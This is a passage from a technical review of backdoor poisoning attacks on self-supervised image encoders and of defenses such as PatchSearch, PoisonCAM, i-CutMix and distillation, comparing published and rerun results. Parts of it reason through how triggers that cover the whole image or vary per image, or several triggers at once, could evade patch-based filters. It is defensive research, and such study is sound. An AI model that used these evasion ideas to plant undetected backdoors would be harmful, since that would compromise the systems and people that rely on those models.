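The clean models had an ASR of 0.5% to 0.7%, so filtering brought the ASR close to the rate of ordinary mistakes in every row. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.6 points. On triggered images, the filtered BYOL model was 0.9 points more accurate than the clean one, probably because of variation between pretraining runs.

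For ViT-B at a poison rate of 0.5%, the final model put an average of 39.8 triggered images in the target category, compared with 27.2 for the clean model. Most of these errors are unrelated to the attack. For example, "vacuum cleaner" had 128 false positives after filtering, but the clean model had 114. The clearest sign of a surviving backdoor is in "laptop", which had 93 false positives, compared with 39 for the clean model.

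The defense also worked on other image sets. In the attack on food photographs, it detected 99.7% of the poisoned images with 54.8% precision, and mean false positives fell from 3,127 to 32. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 61.9% to 8.2%, near the clean model's 7.4%. That baseline is high partly because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes that a misclassified image could fall into.

### A rerun with much worse results

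Qian and colleagues got very different results when they ran the official PatchSearch code. Tejankar and colleagues had not released their trained models, so Qian and colleagues trained their own ViT-B encoders with MoCo-v3. They used the same ten target categories and search settings. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM searched with the same defense models.

| Poison rate (%) | Method | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Images removed | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
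|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | PatchSearch, original | 98.8 | 48.3 | 1,567 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | PatchSearch, rerun | 84.4 | 5.4 | 12,808 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | PoisonCAM | 98.7 | 49.3 | 1,571 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | PatchSearch, original | 99.0 | 59.5 | 2,368 | 70.1 | 63.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | PatchSearch, rerun | 99.0 | 20.9 | 10,741 | 67.4 | 60.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | PoisonCAM | 99.1 | 64.3 | 2,215 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1.1 |

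PoisonCAM's results are far better than those from the PatchSearch rerun but almost identical to the original PatchSearch results. At a poison rate of 0.5%, PoisonCAM and the original PatchSearch results differ by 0.1 points in recall, 1 point in precision and four images in the number removed. So PoisonCAM improves on PatchSearch only if the rerun reflects how PatchSearch normally performs.

The rerun's poor average ASR comes from three categories. The next table gives ASR by target category at a poison rate of 0.5%. The original percentages are calculated from the false-positive counts in Tejankar and colleagues' supplement.

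| Target category | No defense, original | No defense, rerun | PatchSearch, original | PatchSearch, rerun | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 28.5 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ambulance | 15.1 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Laptop | 43.9 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 2.4 |
| Pirate ship | 18.5 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of the other six | 39.9 | 40.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For Rottweiler and the six categories in the last row, the rerun removed the backdoor as effectively as PoisonCAM did. PoisonCAM kept more clean images in those cases, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy.

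The success on Rottweiler is surprising because only two of the top 20 patches (10%) in the rerun contained the trigger. A likely explanation is that these two patches still supplied about a tenth of the classifier's positive examples. With up to 64,000 training examples, half of them positive, that is as many as 3,200 images with the trigger. The network could have learned the trigger from those images while also learning to flag whatever the other 18 patches showed, which would produce high recall and low precision, as in the rerun at a poison rate of 1.0%. For "laptop" and "pirate ship", the top 20 may have contained no trigger patches.

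The two methods were closer on STL-10, where Qian and colleagues tested three target categories. PatchSearch cut the average ASR from 31.7% to 5.1%, and PoisonCAM cut it to 4.1%. PatchSearch removed 744 images on average, with an average precision of 62.5%. If precision had been similar in every category, about 465 of those images would have been poisoned, but each training set had only about 250 poisoned images. Precision must therefore have varied widely, and PatchSearch probably worked well for some categories and badly for at least one.

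### What the top-20 figures count

The reported results differ most for Rottweiler at a poison rate of 0.5%. Tejankar and colleagues report a top-20 accuracy of 100% for PatchSearch, whereas Qian and colleagues report 10%. The abstract of the PoisonCAM paper gives 96% for PoisonCAM and 3% for PatchSearch, but these figures are for the top 100 patches in this category alone.

The two papers use slightly different measures. Tejankar and colleagues count how many of the top 20 images are poisoned. Qian and colleagues examine the patches cut from those images, and define a patch as correct if it contains any part of the trigger. If the patch cut from a poisoned image misses the trigger, the image counts as a success in the original paper and as a failure in the rerun.

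This difference is too small to explain the gap. If 18 of Tejankar and colleagues' top 20 windows had missed the trigger, they would have contained ordinary parts of pictures, which could come from clean images as well as poisoned ones. Half of the Rottweiler images and all the images in the other categories were clean, so the chance of all 18 windows coming from poisoned images would be at most $0.5^{18}$, or about one in 260,000.

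A similar calculation suggests that most of the top 20 images in the rerun were clean. The trigger is 50 pixels wide and always near the middle of the image, so a 60-pixel window placed at random on a poisoned image would touch it about 45% of the time. If all 20 images had been poisoned, random windows would have touched about nine triggers, but Grad-CAM's windows touched two. The images could all have been poisoned if Grad-CAM's windows systematically fell away from the trigger, but then the images' high scores would be hard to explain.

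Both papers measure recall, precision and the number of removed images the same way, so these metrics allow a cleaner comparison. These metrics show the same disagreement.

### Possible causes of the gap

The rerun used different encoders, but their backdoors were no weaker on average, with an ASR of 38.8% without a defense, compared with 34.5% in the original. The search retrieved only two trigger patches for Rottweiler, even though it had the strongest backdoor of the ten, with an ASR of 63.9%. The encoders could differ in another way that affects the search. Tejankar and colleagues trained theirs on eight A100 cards with batches of 1,024 images. Qian and colleagues used four RTX 3090s, which have less memory, and do not report a batch size. Both trained for 200 epochs.

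Bad luck in the random sampling is also an unlikely explanation. It can make the search fail for one category, as it may have done for "ambulance" in some of Tejankar and colleagues' tests. But average precision across ten categories was 5.4%, so none of them can have come close to the original 48.3%. If one had reached it, the other nine would have averaged about 0.6%, and at the reported recall PatchSearch would have had to remove tens of thousands of images from each. The problem also appeared at both poison rates.

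Like PatchSearch, PoisonCAM runs k-means on the embeddings and trains a similar poison classifier. It succeeds on the same encoders, so those steps can work on them. The methods differ in how they locate the candidate patch and in how they score patches and clusters. PatchSearch's scoring rule worked in the original experiments, so the saliency map is the most likely cause of the failure. The scattered Grad-CAM maps that Qian and colleagues show also support this explanation.

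A software problem may explain the rerun's conflicting result. The official code depends on a separate public library for Grad-CAM, which is easy to misapply to a transformer. A ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3 takes its embedding from one summary vector, which gathers information from the 14×14 grid of vectors that represent the image. After the last exchange of information between the summary vector and the grid, changing the grid no longer affects the embedding, so the gradients there are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. A wrong layer or a mismatched library version could ruin the maps without causing an error message. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the rerun.

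The other possibility is that Grad-CAM is unreliable on these encoders. Small differences in pretraining might then decide whether PatchSearch works, which would be a serious weakness in a defense whose user cannot see the trigger. Publishing the original encoders and the top 20 patches from each method would do much to settle the question. When Qian and colleagues reported these results, they had submitted their paper to the IEEE and promised to release their poisoned datasets, code and trained models once it was accepted.

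PatchSearch succeeded in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* and failed in the Noisy Alignment experiment, but these results cannot explain the rerun's result because both tests used different attacks. No third team seems to have run PatchSearch and PoisonCAM on the same encoders.

Conflicting results are common in this field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. A defense's effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, some defenses did much worse than their papers had claimed. The PatchSearch rerun is more troubling because it used the same dataset, type of attack and settings as the original.

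### i-CutMix

The simplest alternative to filtering is i-CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from another image B onto each training image A. The network then has to match the composite to both images, in proportion to their areas:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,\ell_A + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_B$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the usual loss with A as the correct match, $\ell_B$ is the same with B, and $\lambda$ is the share of the composite that comes from A. If a piece of a teapot photograph covers 30% of a Rottweiler photograph, the Rottweiler match gets a weight of 0.7 and the teapot match 0.3.

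Tejankar and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out what weakens the backdoor. They used ViT-B with MoCo-v3, a poison rate of 0.5% and Rottweiler as the only target. The last three rows use the ordinary loss, which treats A as the only correct match.

| Training | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | FP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 70.5 | 42.9 | 1,412 |
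| Full i-CutMix | 75.6 | 70.5 | 268 |
| Pasted crops, ordinary loss | 71.4 | 68.7 | 104 |
| Black boxes, ordinary loss | 71.5 | 42.3 | 1,333 |
| Noise boxes, ordinary loss | 70.5 | 46.7 | 1,480 |

Pasting crops of other images greatly weakened the attack, while pasting black or noise boxes hardly changed it. Tejankar and colleagues suggest that the crops force the network to use the entire image instead of a small part. If a piece of a teapot is pasted onto a Rottweiler, a network that relies only on that piece will match the composite to the wrong image. Black and noise boxes contain nothing from another image, so the network can learn to ignore them. The trigger then remains as useful a clue as before, because everything still visible comes from the right image.

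Pasted crops also spread the trigger to other categories. If every training image receives a crop in each epoch, the 650 poisoned images supply about 650 of those crops, and around 99% of them land on images from other categories. Only some of these crops include the trigger, but those that do weaken its link to Rottweilers. Saha and colleagues' experiments with triggers on random categories suggest that the attack depends on that link.

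This may also explain why the ordinary loss left fewer false positives than the weighted one. Under the weighted loss, a network that detects a pasted trigger is still partly rewarded for matching the composite to the poisoned image, whereas under the ordinary loss the trigger is only a distraction. The weighted loss is still worth using because its accuracy on images without the trigger was more than 4 points higher.

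Evidence from clean encoders supports the idea that i-CutMix makes small patches less influential in general. When Tejankar and colleagues added up the highest poison score in each category, i-CutMix reduced the total by 71.3% for BYOL and 45.4% for ViT-B.

The next table gives mean false positives on triggered images over all ten target categories, with each defense alone and with both. The last column is for an encoder trained on clean data with i-CutMix.

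| Encoder and poison rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 1,709 | 232 | 40 | 19 | 15 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1.0% | 2,536 | 434 | 76 | 41 | 15 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 2,080 | 365 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2, 0.5% | 703 | 124 | 37 | 29 | 27 |

(For i-CutMix on ViT-B at 0.5%, the main paper gives 242, but the ten results in the supplement average 232.)

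i-CutMix alone removed 82% to 86% of the false positives, but the remaining attack was still strong for some categories. On BYOL, "gas mask" kept 932 false positives. Combining i-CutMix with filtering worked better than either did alone, presumably because i-CutMix weakens the effect of any poisoned images the filter misses.

i-CutMix needs no defense model or search, and it improves the encoder. Accuracy on images without the trigger rose by about 5 points for the MoCo encoders and by half a point for BYOL. Its main drawback is that it leaves the poisoned images in the dataset and does not identify them. A defender who wants to confirm an attack or trace its source needs a method like PatchSearch.

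The disagreement over PatchSearch strongly affects the choice between these defenses. On ViT-B at a poison rate of 0.5%, i-CutMix alone left an ASR of 4.7% with an accuracy of 75.6%. In the original experiments, PatchSearch alone left an ASR of 0.8% with an accuracy of 70.2%, a clear gain in security that required a second pretraining run. In the rerun, it left an ASR of 4.8% with an accuracy of 66.9%, which would make i-CutMix the better choice. Qian and colleagues also tested i-CutMix on Rottweiler, where it gave a low ASR and higher accuracy than their rerun of PatchSearch. Combining i-CutMix with PoisonCAM gave the best accuracy.

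### Distilling the encoder on trusted images

Saha and colleagues proposed a defense for people who have some images they know are clean. They train a new encoder, the student, to imitate the backdoored one, the teacher, on those images. The trigger never appears in them, so the student should not learn the teacher's response to it.

The student imitates the teacher's judgments of similarity. For each clean image, both encoders measure how similar it is to a random set of other images, called anchors, and turn the similarities into probabilities. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for anchor $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, the loss is

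$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every anchor. Suppose the teacher gives a teapot photograph probabilities of 0.8 for a teapot anchor and 0.2 for a Rottweiler anchor. The student learns to reproduce those numbers. With the trigger on the teapot, the teacher might give 0.1 and 0.9, but the student never gets that example.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v2 at a poison rate of 1.0%. Tejankar and colleagues added the PatchSearch row to Saha and colleagues' results.

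| Encoder | Trusted data | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | FP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | All | 49.9 | 47.0 | 22.8 |
| Backdoored | None | 50.1 | 31.8 | 1,683.2 |
| Distilled | 25% | 44.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Distilled | 10% | 38.3 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| Distilled | 5% | 32.1 | 29.4 | 53.7 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

Distillation removed nearly all of the attack's effect even with 5% of the data, but it reduced the student's accuracy. With 5%, the student's accuracy on triggered images was 29.4%, compared with 31.8% for the original backdoored encoder. With 25%, it still lost 5.5 points on images without the trigger. PatchSearch lost less than a point because it could train the final model on almost the whole dataset.

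The distilled encoder with 25% trusted data had slightly fewer false positives than PatchSearch. Much of the difference was probably unrelated to the trigger, since the PatchSearch model had 40.1 false positives even on images without the trigger. That model was trained with almost no images of the target category.

The main obstacle to distillation is that it needs trusted data. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images, and someone has to make sure that none of them carries an unknown trigger. Unlike PatchSearch, however, distillation does not need the data the encoder was trained on, so someone who downloads a backdoored encoder could still use distillation.

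### Fine-tuning and masked autoencoders

Defenders can also weaken a backdoor after pretraining by fine-tuning the whole network on clean labeled images instead of fitting only a linear classifier. Masked autoencoders (MAE) need full fine-tuning anyway in these experiments. The table compares the two approaches on ViT-B, with a poison rate of 0.5% and labels for 1% of the training set. Each result is an average over ten target categories, except the MAE result, which is an average over four.

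| Encoder | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | FP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, linear classifier | 70.6 | 46.9 | 1,709 |
| MoCo-v3, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 63.3 | 686 |
| MoCo-v3 with PatchSearch and i-CutMix, fine-tuned | 78.1 | 76.6 | 17 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 65.7 | 53.8 | 98 |

Fine-tuning removed about 60% of the false positives, leaving an ASR of 13.9%. The labeled images contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the network to ignore triggers. A much higher learning rate could erase more of the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues point out that it would also erase useful pretraining and cause overfitting.

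Fine-tuning also produces a separate copy of the whole network for each task, which gives up one of the main advantages of a pretrained encoder. It needs enough labeled images to adjust all the weights, and a task with only a few examples per category may not have them.

MAE resisted the attack much better than fine-tuned MoCo-v3, even without a defense. Its patched accuracy was only 53.8%, probably because MAE has trouble when any patch covers part of the image, even one it hasn't seen before. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, a clean MAE fell from 64.2% to 54.9% when they pasted triggers on the images. The backdoored MAE models averaged 55.0% on triggered images, so poisoning caused no further loss on average. The attack still had some effect on individual categories. With "gas mask" as the target, false positives rose from 52 in the clean model to 291 in the backdoored one.

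How far MAE trails a defended MoCo-v3 in accuracy depends on how many labels are available. With 1% of the labels and the same four target categories, MAE was 12.5 points less accurate on images without the trigger than MoCo-v3 defended with PatchSearch and i-CutMix. With 10% of the labels, that gap was only 0.9 points, although MAE was still 7.4 points behind on triggered images.

Tejankar and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly released encoders pretrained on the full ImageNet. MAE trailed MoCo-v3 by 13 points with 1% of the labels and by 1.2 points with 10%, but led by half a point with all of them. A defender with plenty of labels could therefore choose MAE and lose little ordinary accuracy, but would still need a separate fine-tuned network for every task.

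## The assumption of a small, localized trigger

Nearly every result so far comes from one kind of trigger, a small colored square that the attacker pastes once on each poisoned image. In their conclusion, Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that PatchSearch assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, and that this "may limit its effectiveness against future attacks". PoisonCAM has the same limit, since Qian and colleagues assume a trigger "much smaller than the whole image".

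This localized-patch assumption has four parts, and different steps of the search rely on each.

| Part of the assumption | Where the search relies on it |
|---|---|
| The trigger occupies one region | The saliency map has to single out one square that contains it |
| The trigger is smaller than the object | The flip test needs most of the other picture to stay visible, and PoisonCAM needs most of its masks to miss the trigger |
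| The trigger looks the same in every poisoned image | The poison classifier learns from twenty patches what to look for everywhere else |
| The trigger still works when pasted elsewhere | The flip test pastes it on other images |

An attacker could break one part of this assumption and keep the others, for example by giving the patch different colors in every poisoned image. Each patch might still pass the flip test, but a classifier trained on twenty of them would learn little about the rest. The attack would probably be weaker too, because Saha and colleagues' experiments suggest that the network learns the trigger from repeated exposure to a rigid pattern.

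### Larger and smaller patches

Tejankar and colleagues tested triggers 75 and 100 pixels wide on BYOL encoders, with Rottweiler as the target. The table compares accuracy on triggered images at these sizes with their result for the standard 50-pixel trigger.

| Trigger width (pixels) | Share of the image (%) | Clean model (%) | Backdoored (%) | After PatchSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 60.6 | 39.9 | 61.1 |
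| 75 | 11 | 55.0 | 36.4 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 45.6 | 20.4 | 46.7 |

PatchSearch restored the clean model's accuracy at every trigger size. The 100-pixel result is the most impressive because a square that big hides much of the picture. Its presence alone lowered the clean model's accuracy from 65.7% to 45.6%. Many objects in these photographs are no larger than the square, so the defense worked somewhat beyond its stated limit. However, this result is for one target category with a strong backdoor, and the defender had to try several window sizes to find the right one.

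Nobody seems to have tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with a trigger less than 50 pixels wide. The 8×8 trigger that Tejankar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 covers 6.25% of a 32×32 image, slightly more than the standard trigger covers on ImageNet-100. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports success rates above 50% for its own attack with a trigger 30 pixels wide, which covers 1.8% of the image. A trigger that size could fit inside a single cell of a ResNet-18's 7×7 heatmap.

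### Repeated patches and several targets

In another test, Tejankar and colleagues pasted the trigger five times on each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of its area. On ViT-B, this raised the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 1,997. PatchSearch cut the average to 42, compared with 27 for a clean model.

Repeating the trigger breaks the "one region" part of the assumption. This should hardly affect Grad-CAM, which only has to find one of the five copies. PoisonCAM might do worse, because a 60-pixel mask that hides one copy leaves the other four visible, so the image would often stay in its cluster whichever copy the mask covered. Qian and colleagues did not test repeated triggers, so this is a guess.

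PatchSearch found 99.7% of the poisoned images in the attack on food photographs, which changed the target but not the trigger. The conditions favored the search because every photograph of the target dish carried the trigger, so the dish's clusters probably contained few clean images of it.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target category. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, two attacks that each targeted four categories reached success rates of 94.3% and 92.7%. The top-20 list ranks patches by how many images they move, so a trigger much stronger than the others could fill all twenty places. The poison classifier would then learn only that trigger, and would be trained on images with the other triggers labeled as clean.

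Qian and colleagues poisoned "Rottweiler" and "tabby cat" together, then added "ambulance" as a third target. PoisonCAM's patches captured more of the triggers than PatchSearch's did at every list length from 5 to 500, though both methods captured less as the lists got longer. These averages do not show whether every trigger was on the list, and Qian and colleagues do not report how much of each backdoor survived filtering and retraining. The results for "ambulance" would be the most important to check, since its backdoor was far weaker than the other two in their single-target experiments.

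A defender worried about crowding could remove the first batch of images and run the search again. With the strongest trigger gone, a weaker one would have a better chance of reaching the top 20. Both searches could use the same defense model.

### Patches inside composite images

PatchSearch can fail even when the trigger is small and localized. In its clearest published failure, it found only 46.3% of the poisoned images in the Noisy Alignment attack, which uses the same kind of 50-pixel patch as the attack by Saha and colleagues.

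The trigger sits in the middle of the unrelated half of each composite, and the picture around it differs. These unrelated pictures could scatter the poisoned images over many clusters, leaving the search fewer clusters worth examining closely. The saliency map may not be the problem, because the sample heatmaps in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* are more focused for this attack than for the others it shows.

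The search may also have cropped out part of the trigger. When the two halves lie side by side, the composite is twice as wide as it is high, and the trigger's center is three quarters of the way across. Image-processing programs often crop images to the central square first, which would leave only half of the trigger for the search to find. Training could still have included the whole trigger, because its random crops can fall anywhere in the image.

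CorruptEncoder also combines an object and a trigger in one composite. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports success rates above 90% at a poison rate of 0.5%, with only three pictures of the target object. In the Noisy Alignment experiments on ImageNet-100, an improved version of CorruptEncoder succeeded between 20.4% and 55.1% of the time, depending on the pretraining method. No one seems to have published a test of PatchSearch or PoisonCAM against CorruptEncoder.

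### A trigger that covers the whole image

CTRL departs further from the assumption. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed it to avoid a problem with patches, which random cropping often cuts off. When they fixed a patch in the lower right corner of CIFAR-10 images, the patch had a success rate of 10.5% to 11.2%, about chance for ten classes.

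CTRL's trigger is a faint, regular ripple in the colors of the entire image. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the attack slightly strengthens a few of them. People are less sensitive to small changes in color than in brightness, so the altered image looks normal. The ripple repeats across the image, so every crop contains some of it and both views in a training pair carry the trigger.

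The table gives the attack success rates Li and colleagues measured for both kinds of trigger at a 1% poison rate. They shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64×64 pixels.

| Image set | Trigger | SimCLR (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
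| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

CTRL won every comparison, but the patch was at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues give 5×5 pixels as an example of its size, which is 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. With an 8×8 patch, Tejankar and colleagues' attack on BYOL reached 61.9% at half the poison rate, exactly CTRL's result in the table. (They tested a single target category, so the match is partly luck.)

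Li and colleagues also left blur out of the image augmentations used in training. Blur, which is common in contrastive pretraining, smooths away fine ripples but leaves a large colored patch recognizable. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* repeated the comparison with blur and also tested CTRL without blur on CIFAR-10.

| Image set | Trigger | MoCo-v2 (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) | SimCLR (%) |
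|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, with blur | 67.6 | 40.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL, with blur | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL, no blur | 40.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch, with blur | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL, with blur | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With blur, CTRL barely worked on ImageNet-100, while the patch attack succeeded between a third and roughly two thirds of the time. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found, independently, that adding blur cut CTRL's success rate on ImageNet-100 from 35.6% to 1.0%.

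A defender who uses blur in pretraining is therefore fairly safe from CTRL without any search. If PatchSearch does miss this trigger, that would matter mainly to people who train without blur or face a more robust whole-image trigger.

### Following a whole-image trigger through the search

No one seems to have published a test of PatchSearch or PoisonCAM against CTRL. The outcome has to be inferred from how the steps work, and measurements support that inference for only some of the steps.

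*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* found that triggered images group tightly, so the clustering has the best chance of working.

The heatmap is where the search should start to fail. Suppose one channel of the network, channel $t$, detects the ripple. The ripple is everywhere, so the channel responds with about the same strength $b$ at every position. Grad-CAM's formula then becomes

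$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \alpha_t b + \sum_{k\neq t}\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The trigger's contribution, $\alpha_t b$, raises the whole map evenly, so the other channels determine which cell is hottest. The window therefore lands on the part of the dog most typical of the cluster, such as its head.

PoisonCAM has the same problem when it masks parts of an image. Each mask hides about 7% of the image, and so about 7% of the ripple, wherever the mask falls. Differences between the masks' outlier scores come from what else they cover. PoisonCAM relies on the idea that covering the trigger returns an image to its true cluster, which does not apply here because no mask removes the trigger.

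Whatever window the method chooses will contain some of the ripple. A 60-pixel square holds 7% of a 224×224 image, and the question is how far that fragment could move another picture. Li and colleagues offer a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of two parts:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here $x_*$ is the triggered image, $x$ is the same image without the trigger, $r$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the mixture (unrelated to the channel weights above). In a ResNet, each entry of the embedding is an average over all positions, so a fragment covering 7% of the image should have about a fourteenth of the whole trigger's effect. If the whole ripple gave $\alpha = 0.5$, the fragment would give about 0.04. The flip images start near the centers of their clusters, so a shift that small would rarely move one into another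 cluster.

A patch trigger loses nothing in this way because the window contains the whole patch. The network also learned the patch as a small part of a larger image, which is how it appears in the flip test. CTRL's ripple, however, always filled the entire view during pretraining.

A measurement by Li and colleagues makes a high poison score even less likely. The attacker can use a faint ripple in the training images, to avoid notice, and a stronger one at test time. With the ripple at its training strength, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 36% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. It reached 99% only with a much stronger ripple at test time. The search can cut patches only from the training images, so it would be testing a small piece of the fainter ripple.

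Enlarging the window would capture more of the ripple, but it would also raise the scores of ordinary patches.

If no trigger scores well, the poison classifier will learn from whatever ordinary patches reach the top 20. Some of these might come from poisoned images and contain the ripple, but training randomly resizes each patch, which changes the spacing of the waves, and applies MoCo-v2's augmentations, including blur. The classifier would therefore have little chance of learning the ripple, the one feature that all the poisoned images share.

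The result would probably resemble that of running PatchSearch on a clean set, where it removed about 5% of the images. If it removed poisoned images at that rate, 95% of them would remain, and the final model would have nearly as strong a backdoor as the defense model. This prediction is based on the method's design, and testing it would take relatively little effort for this field because the code for both CTRL and PatchSearch is public.

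The closest thing to a measurement comes from Neural Cleanse, a defense for classifiers that tries to reconstruct a single pattern that would make the model assign every image to one class. It raises an alarm when its anomaly index exceeds 2. Against CTRL, the index averaged 0.72 and the defense failed every time. This is weak evidence about trigger shape because, according to Sun and colleagues, Neural Cleanse has trouble with contrastive encoders in general.

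### Triggers that differ from image to image

Sun and colleagues' own attack breaks all four parts of the assumption. A trained network faintly changes the whole image in a way that depends on what the image shows. When the target was the nautilus, a shellfish, one picture gained a pattern resembling tentacles. At a poison rate of 1% on ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded between 96.5% and 99.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% to 46.6% for CTRL and 6.2% to 13.9% for a patch. With blur, the success rate was still 99.1%.

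The seven defenses that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 did not include PatchSearch. PatchSearch should struggle for the same reasons as with CTRL. The flip test would also have a new problem, because a fragment made for one image may have no effect on another.

Part of the attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* may not be a backdoor. Sun and colleagues' altered images fooled clean encoders between 80% and 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and, judging from the adjusted success rates, between 8.5% and 30.5% of the time on ImageNet-100. The alterations apparently make a picture look like the target category to almost any encoder. A filter could not prevent these errors even if it removed every poisoned image.

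Sun and colleagues report a success rate of about 10% for encoders without a backdoor on CIFAR-10. This is the chance rate for ten classes, so they may have measured it on images without the trigger. Distillation lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 90.3% to 81.1%, far less than it did for Saha and colleagues' patch backdoor. This is consistent with clean encoders also misclassifying images with the trigger, since a student that has never seen the trigger would then make the same errors.

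*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) presents another attack, INACTIVE, whose changes are invisible and vary from image to image. Neural Cleanse failed to detect it, which the paper attributes to that defense's reliance on finding the same pixel pattern in every image. The paper also observes that patch triggers tend to create compact hot zones in heatmaps, which PatchSearch depends on. It mainly compares INACTIVE with BadEncoder, in which the attacker tampers with a trained encoder and then releases it, so PatchSearch would have no poisoned training set to search.

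A trigger can even be a feature of the scene. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, distinguish static patches from semantic triggers, such as an object in an unusual color or orientation. A saliency map might well highlight a blue dog, but pasting a square of its fur onto an image of a teapot would not produce a blue teapot. It is therefore hard to predict how such a trigger would score in the flip test.

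### Why patches are still worth defending against

Abbasi and colleagues warn that defenses designed for compact, visible patches can fail badly against blended, frequency-based or image-specific triggers. They also say that localized triggers are common in physical-world attacks. Qian and colleagues focus on patches for a similar reason, citing the patches' "substantial feasibility and destructiveness".

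The physical argument is a good one for systems that use cameras. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a sign, and the camera will record it. To add a faint ripple to the whole image, the attacker would normally need to alter the file after the camera produces it.

The argument is much weaker when attackers supply the files themselves. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter controls every pixel, so they can use a whole-image trigger as easily as a patch, and it is harder for a moderator to notice.

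PatchSearch's published tests all use squares that a program pasted onto the images. A photographed sticker would vary in angle, lighting and size, so it would fit less well with the assumption that the trigger looks the same every time. But the search only examines training images, so an attacker could paste flat digital squares onto those and show a printed sticker to the camera only after the model is trained. The search would then run on the same kind of images as in the published tests.

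## Detecting poisoned images without locating a patch

A detector that doesn't need to locate the trigger could also catch triggers like CTRL's, which cover the whole image. Some such methods check the embeddings for unusual density. Others compare the suspect encoder with trusted data or trusted encoders, or try to reconstruct each image from its embedding.

Some of these methods filter a training set, as PatchSearch does, while others screen the images that users send to a trained encoder. Screening suits someone who downloaded the encoder and never saw its training data.

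### Dense groups of embeddings

The embeddings of triggered images can lie much closer together than those of any clean category, and *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* uses this to filter training sets. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect set, computes the embeddings and clusters them with DBSCAN instead of k-means. DBSCAN builds clusters around images that have at least $N_{\min}$ images within a distance $\varepsilon$, and leaves images in sparse regions unclustered. The defender then removes the densest clusters.

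The experimenters set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3. To choose this value, they computed each image's average distance to its $N_{\min}$ nearest neighbors, sorted the averages and found where the curve bends most sharply. They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, apparently with the frequency trigger used in most of the paper. Without a defense, that attack succeeded 98.3% of the time at a 1% poison rate.

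| Poison rate (%) | $N_{\min}$ | Recall (%) | Clean images removed (%) | ASR after retraining (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 96.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 80.1 |
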